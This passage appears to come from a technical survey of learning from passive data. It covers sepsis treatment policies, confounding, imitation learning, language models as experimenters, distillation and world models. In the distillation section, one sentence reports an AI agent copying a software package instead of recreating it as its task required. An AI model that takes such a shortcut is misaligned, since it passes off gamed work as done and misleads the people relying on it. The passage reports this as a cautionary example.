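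Value estimates avoid this problem because they can join steps from different records. One patient's record may show what a drug does in the first hour, and another's may show what happens from there. The log then has to cover only the individual situations the policy would meet and the actions it would take in them, not whole sequences of them. However, the description of each situation must include everything that affects what happens next, and the family of functions used to estimate values must be suitable. The learner usually relied on the same assumptions to find the policy, so if they are wrong, the evaluation may repeat the mistake instead of exposing it.

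### Learning to treat sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after doctors give fluids, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital. Doctors also give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Sepsis became a standard test for offline reinforcement learning because doctors make these treatment decisions repeatedly and hospitals record them in detail.

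The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London presented in 2018. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a proof of concept that recommends treatment for patients with sepsis. Its developers reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the system recommended. The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* says that Su and colleagues offered similar evidence for a policy on fluids, but that the lack of prospective studies limited the algorithm's clinical usefulness.

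Evidence of this kind is weak because doctors often give an unusually large dose when a patient is doing badly. Patients whose doses differ from the recommendation may therefore die more often, even if the recommendation has no merit. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that the field faced a "severe evaluation challenge", both in scoring treatments during learning and in judging the final policy.

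Doctors treat septic shock with norepinephrine and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied this narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study). They learned a policy from data on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's stay into one-hour steps, and the only choice at each step was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock.

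The researchers then applied the policy to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, compared with 31% for the doctors. It would also usually have started the drug sooner, while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The odds of death were 19% lower when the doctors' actions agreed with the policy than when they differed. For example, if 40% of patients died when the actions differed, about 35% would die when they agreed.

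These figures also show poor coverage. At most 36% of the patients for whom the policy advised vasopressin can have received it, so for most of them the log contains no outcome under that advice. The data also lacked the source of the infection and how long doctors took to control it, either of which could be a confounder. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding could bias both the policy and its evaluation. Their checks included a placebo test of whether agreement with the policy was linked to dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, which no treatment should affect.

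The benefit is larger than earlier trials suggest. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that in randomized trials, patients given vasopressin or similar drugs were 5% less likely to die, with an uncertainty range from 13% less likely to 4% more likely. According to the guide, the result calls for caution, but vasopressin may help more if doctors start it at the right time in the right patients. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

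*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later used two of the same databases and found no clear benefit from early vasopressin. It compared patients who received vasopressin in the first three hours of shock with patients who received only norepinephrine. Without adjustment, 53.8% of the vasopressin group died, compared with 38.1% of the others, but the vasopressin group had been sicker from the start. After adjustment, the difference in the larger database was 1.6 percentage points, with a range from 7.8 points fewer deaths to 5.5 points more. That range includes a benefit as large as the one in OVISS, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They also address different questions, because a policy that picks the right patients could help even if early vasopressin does nothing on average.

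A policy can be best on average and still harm many people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients and two rounds of treatment. Surgery in both rounds gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Using medication in the second round lowers the total to 29 and halves the rate of harm. The paper's method penalizes such harm when learning a policy. It has to assume how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, because that relationship is counterfactual and can't be determined from logged data.

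All these sepsis studies judged their policies on past patients. The team behind OVISS plans to use its model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute with waiting until it reaches 0.4. The OVISS policy typically started vasopressin at 0.20 and the doctors at 0.37. VASSPR can therefore test whether starting early saves lives, but not whether a learned policy chooses better than a simple threshold.

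### When the log omits the reason for a decision

The margins in ordinary pessimism account for small samples but not for confounders. In the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mainly to severe cases, 59% of treated patients and 80% of untreated patients recovered, even though the drug helped. If nobody recorded severity, a pessimistic learner would reject the drug, however many patients the log contained. Rawat (2026) draws the same distinction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, noting that learning about one policy from another policy's data does not by itself make the conclusions causal.

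Learning from medical logs can be dangerous when they omit the reasons for doctors' decisions. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors withdraw treatments that no longer serve a purpose. If the log doesn't record the move, it shows only that doctors stop treating very sick patients, and a model trained on it may recommend the same for patients who could recover. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) mention this risk as a reason for their work in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*.

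One response is to assume the worst about anything a confounder could have hidden. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) introduces Causal DQN, which extends Manski's bounds to sequences of decisions. For each action, the method uses the recorded results from cases where people took that action. In all other cases, it assumes the action would have led to the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation.

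For a single decision, these low estimates are Manski's lower limits, which in the drug example were 29.5% recovery with the drug and 40% without it. The method therefore withholds the drug and guarantees that at least 40% of patients will recover. The guarantee is correct, since 65% would recover without the drug, but 72.5% would recover if everyone took it. Such low estimates favour whatever people did most often. This is a sensible default if those people were experts, but it leaves little room to improve on them.

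Causal DQN did much better in video games. In one test, an expert program played the table-tennis game Pong, and the learner saw the screen with the opponent hidden. The expert tended to aim at the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots at the centre looked more effective than they were. Standard methods did not learn to play well from these records, but Causal DQN learned a policy that relied on its own position and the ball. Causal DQN beat the standard method in all twelve games where the expert could see something the learner could not. Researchers can check such results by playing the game, which is much safer than testing a drug policy on patients.

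The method of Liao, Ren and Yang makes stronger assumptions and can give more precise answers. It uses instruments, such as reminders sent to randomly chosen doctors, and proxies, which are recorded traces of the hidden factor, such as how often nurses check on a patient, which may reflect how ill the patient looks. The method combines several datasets that each supply part of the missing information and finds the effects consistent with all of them. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those effects. In the simplest setting, four times as much data halves the error, which worst-case limits cannot offer. But no one can confirm from a log alone that an instrument or a proxy is valid, and the experiments so far are numerical.

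People who run a system can also prevent the problem when they create the log. Jiang and Xie note that systems making one-step decisions often choose at random a small part of the time so that their logs will be useful later. If a news site picks the headline at random for one visitor in 100 and stores the probability of each choice, its log contains a small randomized trial. A few visitors see a worse headline, but randomly choosing a patient's dose of vasopressin would be much harder to accept.

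## Learning from records of other people's experiments

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what an expert did, so unlike offline reinforcement learning, it doesn't need a log that includes rewards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, say engineers like it because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is often easier than writing a reward for grasping, and because the learner doesn't have to explore. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers record which action the expert took in each situation and train a neural network to predict the action from the situation. Language models learn from existing text in much the same way, with the writer as the expert and the next word as the action.

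The training itself harms nobody, because the expert has already taken all the actions. Problems appear when the learner starts to act.

### Small errors in unfamiliar places

Suppose a cloned driving program drifts a little further to the right than the human driver would have. The human was rarely in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of driving from it, and the program's next action is more likely to be wrong. A wrong action then takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

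Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard calculation. A task lasts T steps, and each wrong step costs at most 1. In the situations that the expert met, the learner picks the wrong action on a fraction ε of the steps. Its total extra cost can then be as high as:

T² × ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, this is an average of 10 errors per run, although one error per 1,000 steps would suggest only 0.1. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. The learner then gets the first step wrong in one run out of ten, and if it never recovers, it gets all 100 steps of that run wrong.

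Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

With DAgger, the extra loss is roughly u × T × ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. But if a wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. DAgger therefore helps only with mistakes that an expert could recover from.

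It also gives up the main safety advantage of imitation, because a half-trained policy has to act. Ross and colleagues tried it in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless. In traffic, step 2 would be dangerous even if the expert kept control part of the time.

Later work has shown that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's need not grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. Foster and colleagues found conditions under which plain cloning avoids it. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly and use the same policy at every step. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes the learner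 for giving a low probability to what the expert did.

The argument is simplest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. A candidate policy that disagrees with the expert anywhere in a demonstration is ruled out, and a longer demonstration gives more chances to catch a disagreement. Leaving aside constants, with N candidate policies and n demonstrations, the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a whole run is about:

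ln(N) / n

With 1,000 candidates and 700 demonstrations, this is about 1%, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. A longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one if only success or failure at the end counts, but if every step carries its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to the task's length. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did no worse as the task got longer, as predicted.

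Real learners often can't represent the expert, for example because a human driver hears a siren and the program has only a camera. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners with incomplete information in simulated control tasks and found that the errors of cloned policies grew strongly with the length of the task. Together with the results of Foster and colleagues, this suggests that errors accumulate more because the learner can't represent the expert than because it has too few demonstrations.

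A further problem for robots is that actions such as steering angles can take any value, so a learner will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. In their proof, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and the corrections an expert uses to steady one would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the learner would then not be imitating the expert. In their simulation, random actions and no action eventually did better than every learned policy.

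This result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation. In the simulation, committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and so did using a more flexible policy that can produce quite different actions in the same situation. Varied demonstrations also help, because they show how the expert recovers from many positions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable and the demonstrations are not varied enough, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error.

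### Copying a by-product of the expert's action

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of what it sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving programs trained on the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered, and it drives well despite having less information.

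As with the barometer, the light in the recordings is an excellent sign that the driver is braking, but switching it on would not make anyone brake. Testing the program on more recordings would not expose the mistake, because the light and the brake go together in those too. In one experiment, de Haan and colleagues printed the expert's previous action on the screen of the game Pong. The learner that saw it predicted the expert's moves better than a learner that didn't, but played worse.

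They also cite an earlier experiment with a realistic driving game. A program given the car's recent path predicted the human's actions better than one without it, because drivers mostly continue what they have just been doing. But when it drove, it went a little over half as far as the other program and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. With ten inputs there are 1,024 subsets, each representing a different guess about what the expert responds to. The learner then chooses among these guesses either by querying the expert about situations where they lead to different actions, or by trying the resulting policies and comparing their rewards. Both methods require new interaction, though de Haan and colleagues report needing far fewer queries than DAgger.

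The problem is still unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several current versions of it, including cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each version has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another version. The general alternative is to keep asking the expert, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

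### Treating one's own action as evidence

An expert often knows something that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The records used to train a model include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

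In the records, a prize follows every choice. As a prediction about the expert this is right, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. But when the model itself has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty:

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The model has treated its own guess as an informed expert's. The same could happen to a program trained on medical notes that omit a laboratory result. After writing "start antibiotics", it may continue as though the laboratory had found an infection, because the doctors who wrote those words in its training data had usually seen a result showing one.

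The correct method is for the model to treat its past actions as interventions and learn only from what followed them. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2, but it should not treat its choice of box 1 as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues stress that applying this rule requires knowing the causal structure, which it may not be possible to learn from the records. The error disappears if the model can see all the information the expert used. Otherwise, developers can correct it by letting the model act during training while an expert supplies the right action, which again requires a live teacher.

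### Pearl's argument and an answer to it

Pearl argued in 2018 that the limits of passive observation apply to machine learning in general. A learning program adjusts its parameters to improve some measure computed from its data. Whatever the measure, he said, a program that refers to nothing outside the data can learn only associations, whether it trains a deep neural network or fits a line through points on a graph. On this view, it cannot answer questions about interventions it has not encountered, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.

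The argument works for a program that studies sales figures or X-rays, but text is different because people write down what they know about causes. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, because he had overlooked the possibility that training text contains causal information. He still thought that ChatGPT was repeating this information without having a causal model, and that it would not apply an answer to a new problem with the same structure.

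Lampinen and colleagues addressed that doubt in 2023. They trained agents to imitate an expert experimenter, then tested them on causes that were not in the training data.

Their theoretical argument divides the expert's behaviour into two stages. In the first, the expert sets each variable in turn and sees what changes. Because this routine is fixed, an imitator can repeat it on a system it has never seen, and doing so produces all the information needed to work out the causal structure. In the second stage, the expert uses the results to reach a goal. The imitator now has the same results, so it could in principle choose as well as the expert would. This differs from the boxes example, where the expert's knowledge came from outside the record, because here the expert learns everything from experiments that the record includes.

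Lampinen and colleagues tested this with five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment, then found out which variable it had to maximize. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the strongest influence on E came through D, and in the hardest version D was the best variable to set. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value.

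This success depended on the variety of the training data. The main training set included 1,277 different patterns of connections. When trained on 428 patterns, the agent did less well on new ones, and when trained on 195, it did poorly.

In a second task, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. The agent learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen in training. So it had learned to use the cue to choose its experiments, as well as to follow a routine.

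In a harder task, the agent earned a reward for picking an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, but it was not told which of the three counted. It could change an object's features to test a guess. Agents learned this task much better if training also required them to predict explanations in words, such as "this object is uniquely square". In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in all three respects, so the rewards could not show which one mattered. Agents later chose by shape if they had learned to predict explanations about shape, and by texture if the explanations were about texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide the reference to the outside world that Pearl had asked for.

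They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They put the object task into words and showed the model four example games, in which only two of the three features counted. In a new game where the third feature counted, the model could run the experiments and use the results, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The test was favourable, since the researchers chose the best of ten sets of examples for each condition, and the model did worse when the demonstrator stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer.

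All of these learners still needed to intervene for themselves after training. When Lampinen and colleagues had the agent watch the five variables instead of experimenting on them, it performed much worse, and it did worse still when it got no information.

Passive training therefore postpones trial and error instead of removing it, and can make the later trials dangerous. The expert in the five-variable task set each variable to an extreme value to see what happened, which is sensible in a simulation. Imitation doesn't train a model to be more careful than the people whose experiments it copies, so the model might use the same strategy in a chemical plant, where it would be reckless.

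Lampinen and colleagues point out that their causal systems were small and had no loops, and that they designed their agents to fit those systems. They consider it an open question whether the method would work in the real world, where the range of possible experiments is far wider.

### Language models as experimenters

More recent tests give language models harder problems. These tests show how well current systems choose experiments, but they can't show what passive learning achieves by itself, because developers now also train the models by reinforcement learning.

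People often look only for evidence that fits their guess. Suppose the hidden rule for sets of three numbers is "increasing numbers", and a person is told that 2, 4, 6 fits it. If they guess "even numbers", they may try 8, 10, 12 and get another yes. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the error. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found this bias in language models, to varying degrees. Individual models discovered between 6% and 78% of the hidden rules. Training models on examples of better questioning reduced the bias, and the improvement carried over to another kind of discovery task.

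*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) asked models to draw the arrows between causes and effects after a limited number of interventions. The score penalizes both missing and wrong arrows. A conventional statistical method scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Drawing arrows at random scored 23.6%, which shows that the test needs adjusting, as Deb and colleagues acknowledge. The models tended to draw too many arrows, while the statistical method drew fewer and was more often right.

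*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find out why the output of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, had dropped, and recommend a repair. Each system had about 25 controls, and the model could run 15 experiments before making its recommendation. The controls had realistic names but randomly assigned effects, so a model could not rely on what it had read about such systems. To succeed, it had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the cause.

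GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4%. Yet Gemini answered 96% of questions correctly in a companion test that specified which causal comparison to make, so choosing what to test is evidently a separate skill from interpreting a result.

The models had the most trouble when a repair had several parts. When two independent causes each explained some of the loss, GPT-6 Astra found an adequate repair 6% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Both did about as badly when a treatment helped one group and harmed another. But Chen and colleagues report that models that happened to try a working repair nearly always recommended it.

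*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,727 attempts by 13 models to find the source of such errors. The models had to find which variables directly affect an outcome. If a new fertilizer improves the harvest only by feeding worms, for example, its effect on the harvest is indirect. To test for a direct effect, an experimenter has to hold the number of worms fixed. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not guess the answer from general knowledge.

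In the simpler version of the task, 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could assign to a stage came from designing the experiments rather than interpreting the results. One model found the right structure in 14 of 15 cases when given data from well-controlled experiments, but in only 9 when given the same amount of data from poorly controlled ones.

The 94.4% somewhat overstates the role of experiments. This benchmark has no hidden confounders, so a model could also find direct effects by correctly adjusting plain observations. In 80% of the cases in the simpler version where the researchers had stored such observations, the model had collected enough of them but failed to make the comparison. So part of the problem is that models don't use the passive data they already have.

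A larger budget can hide poor experimental design. When Liu and colleagues increased the budget 125-fold, success in the simpler version rose from 17% to 78%. The models improved mainly by testing more variables, and even at the highest budget they ran at least one controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. In a simulation, this wastes a little computing time. But each intervention in *ACED* used a fresh batch of 400 units, so 15 interventions would use 6,000. If those units were hospital patients, a model that needed many times more trials than a good scientist would expose many more people to risk.

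These weaknesses may not last, because developers can train for the skill directly. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewarded a model for choosing questions whose answers were expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. The model became better at gathering information, including in subject areas it had not been trained on. The reward does not account for damage an experiment might cause, so a developer using it outside a simulation would have to address that separately.

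### Learning from a teacher's transcripts

Imitators can also copy other AI systems. In distillation, developers train a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. If the teacher learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning, its transcripts contain the methods that worked, and the student can learn those methods without repeating the teacher's failures.

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It trained two models with 32 billion parameters, one by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation, using about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the 2024 problems from an American mathematics competition, the distilled model about 73%, and R1, which is much larger, about 80%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was effective and took little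 computing power, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Copying fixed transcripts works less well if the teacher makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher that usually takes the right step but sometimes takes a random one, and a student that is meant to perform as well as the teacher would without these mistakes. If the teacher makes a mistake on 2% of steps, fewer than 2% of its 200-step transcripts are free of mistakes, and only about two in a billion of its 1,000-step transcripts are. The student therefore sees hardly any examples of the situations it would reach late in a long solution if it made no mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of transcripts it needs can grow exponentially with their length.

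The growth is much slower if the student writes its own solutions and the teacher shows at each step what it would have done. This method, on-policy distillation, is DAgger with a language model as the expert. Because the student reaches the later situations itself, it can get advice about them. In the main result, the interaction needed grows with the square of the solution's length, provided the student knows how the teacher's slips are distributed. In Sriraman and colleagues' tests on addition and school mathematics problems, their version clearly beat copying fixed transcripts when the teacher was unreliable, and did about as well when the teacher was reliable.

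On-policy distillation makes the student act during training. Its mistakes are harmless if it only writes solutions to mathematics problems, but if it has access to real computers, they can do damage before the teacher gives feedback.

Someone still has to make the original attempts. DeepSeek's model practised largely on problems whose answers a program could check, so most failures wasted only computing time. Any number of students can then learn from one teacher's attempts, so risky attempts don't have to be repeated for each student. But the students also learn whatever else the teacher picked up. OpenAI's agent, for example, copied a software package instead of recreating it. A student trained on that transcript would learn to do the same, unless somebody noticed the transcript and removed it first.

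## Practising in a simulator or a stored copy of the world

DeepSeek's model could safely fail at thousands of mathematics problems because nothing outside the computer depended on its answers. Developers can get some of the same safety for driving or browsing the web by letting the learner practise in a simulator or stored copy that behaves like the real thing. The learner's crashes then hurt nobody, but the policy can learn the wrong behaviour from any mistake in the simulator.

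### From a recording to a policy

Engineers can write some simulators by hand, because they know the laws that govern a falling box or a turning wheel. When nobody can write down the rules, they train a world model on recorded data:

1. People or machines act in the real world, and engineers record each situation, the action taken and the situation that followed.
2. A neural network learns to predict the next situation, and often the reward, from the current situation and the action.
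3. The policy starts from a recorded situation and picks an action. The model predicts the result, the policy picks again, and training adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward.
4. Engineers use the finished policy in the real world.

If the learner took none of the actions in step 1, its data are passive, and it first acts in the real world in step 4.

A system can also use a world model while it acts. In model-predictive control, it simulates several courses of action, takes the first step of the best one, observes the actual result and plans again.

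Many offline reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action directly from the log, without building a world model. A world model takes more work, but people can reuse it for new tasks, because the way a forklift moves doesn't depend on what somebody wants it to fetch. They can also see what a policy does in the model before letting it act in the real world.

### Diamonds from recorded play

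Researchers often test world models on Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Each game has a new, randomly generated world, so memorizing a route is useless.

*Dreamer*, the program presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It practised in a world model, but it gathered the data for that model by playing the game itself. All the Dreamer agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's normal 20 steps a second. Playing the game harmed nobody, but a robot that learned to cook this way would break many things while gathering its data.

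Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not play the game at all during training. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from offline data. It also did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned offline, and it used a hundredth of the data. The experiments used models with 2 billion parameters, 1.6 billion of them in the part that predicts what happens next.

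Policies that practised in the world model beat policies that only cloned the recorded players. Learning to predict the game also seems to have helped without practice, because among the cloned policies, those built on the world model's internal representation of the game did better than those built on Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, and those trained from scratch.

Obtaining a diamond for the first time is a much weaker achievement than obtaining one reliably, and an agent that usually fails is acceptable in Minecraft but not in traffic. Minecraft also makes learning from recordings unusually easy. Recordings show the same screen the players saw, so few of the players' reasons for acting are hidden. Players also take risks because dying in the game has minor consequences, so the recordings are likely to show what happens to someone who falls into lava, whereas recordings of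 careful drivers contain very few crashes.

### Asking people about imagined accidents

A world model predicts what will happen, but somebody still has to specify which results are bad. In the usual training from human feedback, people judge what the agent has already done, so an agent has to drive into a ditch before anyone can mark that as dangerous. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method, ReQueST, in which people judge behaviour that the agent has not carried out.

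ReQueST needs a model that generates starting situations and another that predicts the effects of actions. Both can learn from safe demonstrations by an expert or from records of random actions. The method then generates short sequences of behaviour, and a person gives every step a reward. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those rewards. Once the person is satisfied with its predictions, an agent uses model-predictive control to act in the real environment.

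Choosing sequences at random would waste the person's time, so ReQueST searches for four types:

- behaviour on which several versions of the reward model disagree, because the person's answer will be most informative there;
- behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which exposes cases where the reward model is wrongly enthusiastic;
- behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which is likely to include dangerous situations;
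- behaviour unlike anything shown before, whatever its predicted reward.

In a racing game, a search for behaviour with low rewards produced a short video of a car leaving the road as fast as it could. A person could mark this behaviour as bad without the danger of trying it in a real car.

Leike and Reddy tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task. The agent started in the lower left corner of a square, close to the goal, during training, and in the upper right corner, close to a trap, during the test. Agents that collected data by acting in the training environment reached the goal straight away, so they never learned about the trap. They crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. During training, ReQueST generated hypothetical situations in and around the trap and requested feedback on them. With enough feedback, its crash rate fell to zero, though it reached the goal in only about 60%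 to 80% of runs. In the racing game, its best reward was near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

These experiments used programs that simulated users instead of real people. Real users get tired and disagree, and they may misjudge a blurred, computer-generated picture of a road. Leike and Reddy also found a conflict between realistic and informative questions, and the best balance differed from task to task. They acknowledge that a good model of a visually complex environment can be hard to obtain, and that they had tried only fairly simple simulated environments.

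Obtaining that model can also require the dangerous exploration that ReQueST is meant to avoid. Data from random actions would include falls into ditches, but somebody would have to let the robot act at random near ditches. Safe demonstrations avoid this, but then the model has to predict falls without any examples of them. Its predictions may be good enough if a person only needs to recognize the edge of the ditch and label it as dangerous, but not if the danger comes from an effect missing from the data, such as skidding on ice that looks like wet tarmac. The model would show the car braking normally on the ice, and the person would rate that behaviour as good.

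### When practice finds the model's mistakes

Training in a world model is a search for behaviour with a high predicted reward. The prediction can be high because the behaviour is good or because the model overestimates its reward, and the search selects the behaviour in either case.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses among 1,000 routes that all take equally long, and the model's estimate for each route has an independent random error, typically about a minute. The route that looks fastest will on average seem 3.2 minutes faster than it is. With a million routes, the gap grows to about 4.9 minutes. Offline reinforcement learning overestimates rarely tried actions for the same reason. But practice in a model is so easy that the policy can try far more options than any log contains. More training can then make the policy worse in reality while its score in the model keeps rising.

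Larger gaps in a model do more damage. If no recorded car drove through a hedge, the model may predict that a car can pass through one as it would through tall grass. A policy rewarded for speed will then learn to take shortcuts through hedges.

Pessimism works here too. Engineers can train several world models on the same data, and lower the predicted reward wherever they disagree:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

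λ sets how cautious the policy is. If four models predict that the car can drive safely through the hedge and a fifth predicts a crash, the penalty makes the policy favour the road. ReQueST looks for disagreement instead of avoiding it, which is sensible because its trials are imaginary and a person checks them. Neither approach helps if all the models make the same mistake, as models trained on the same recordings often do.

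### Errors that grow from step to step

A world model predicts the second step from its own prediction of the first, so an early error carries over into everything later. If the model overstates a quantity by 1% at each step and the errors multiply, then after 100 steps the prediction is too high by a factor of:

1.01^100 ≈ 2.7

After 1,000 steps the factor is about 21,000, and the prediction is worthless.

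In some systems, earlier errors shrink over time. In a room with a thermostat, for example, a wrong temperature drifts back towards the right one. If each step removes a tenth of the existing error and adds one percentage point of new error, the total never exceeds 10 points. A world model can therefore be reliable over long periods for a heating system and useless within seconds for a car on ice, even with the same error per step.

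One remedy is to practise in short stretches, each starting from a real recorded situation. Model-predictive control similarly limits the growth of errors, because the system checks its position after every action. At the same rate of error, a ten-step plan is out by only about 10%. But a system that plans ten steps ahead can't predict damage that appears after 50, so short plans are least suitable where actions have delayed effects.

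Memory is a related limit. Dreamer 4's world model for Minecraft works with the last 192 frames, which would be just under ten seconds at 20 frames a second. A 20-minute search for a diamond lasts 125 times as long. If the player leaves a cave and comes back a minute later, those frames no longer show what the cave looked like.

### A simulated trial with a hidden confounder

A world model learned from passive data estimates the first of these probabilities, while a policy needs the second:

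P(next situation | situation, action)

P(next situation | situation, do(action))

The two are equal if the recorded situation includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. This condition roughly holds for Minecraft recordings but often fails for medical records.

Suppose engineers train a world model on the records of the hospital that gave a drug mainly to severe cases, but leave out the patients' severity. They can run a perfectly randomized trial inside the model, using a coin flip to decide which of a million simulated patients get the drug. The trial will show that the drug lowers recovery by 21 percentage points, with a tiny margin of error. In reality, the drug raises recovery by 7.5 points. If the engineers include severity, the same trial gives the right answer.

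The coin flip doesn't help in the first case because the simulated patients have no severity variable to separate from treatment. The model's estimate of the drug's effect is already wrong. Checking the model against more of the hospital's records would not expose the error, because the model would predict those records correctly.

Driving data can mislead a world model in a similar way. Drivers honk at pedestrians who look about to step into the road, so in recordings, pedestrians step out more often after a honk. A world model that can't see what the driver noticed may predict that honking makes people step out, and a policy trained in that model would learn not to honk.

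### Cars, robots and traffic that cannot react

Simulators for cars and robots usually combine written rules with recorded data. The rules, such as how a car's weight shifts in a bend, don't depend on anyone's past choices and so have no confounders, but their numbers can be wrong. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a walking robot will learn steps that make it slip.

Engineers often deal with this by changing the simulator's settings from one practice run to the next, a method called domain randomization. If they think the floor's friction is about 0.4, they might train the robot on values from 0.2 to 0.6 so that it can't rely on any one value. The robot may walk more slowly than one trained on the exact value. It is also prepared only for what the engineers thought to vary, so something they left out, such as a loose rug, may still trip it.

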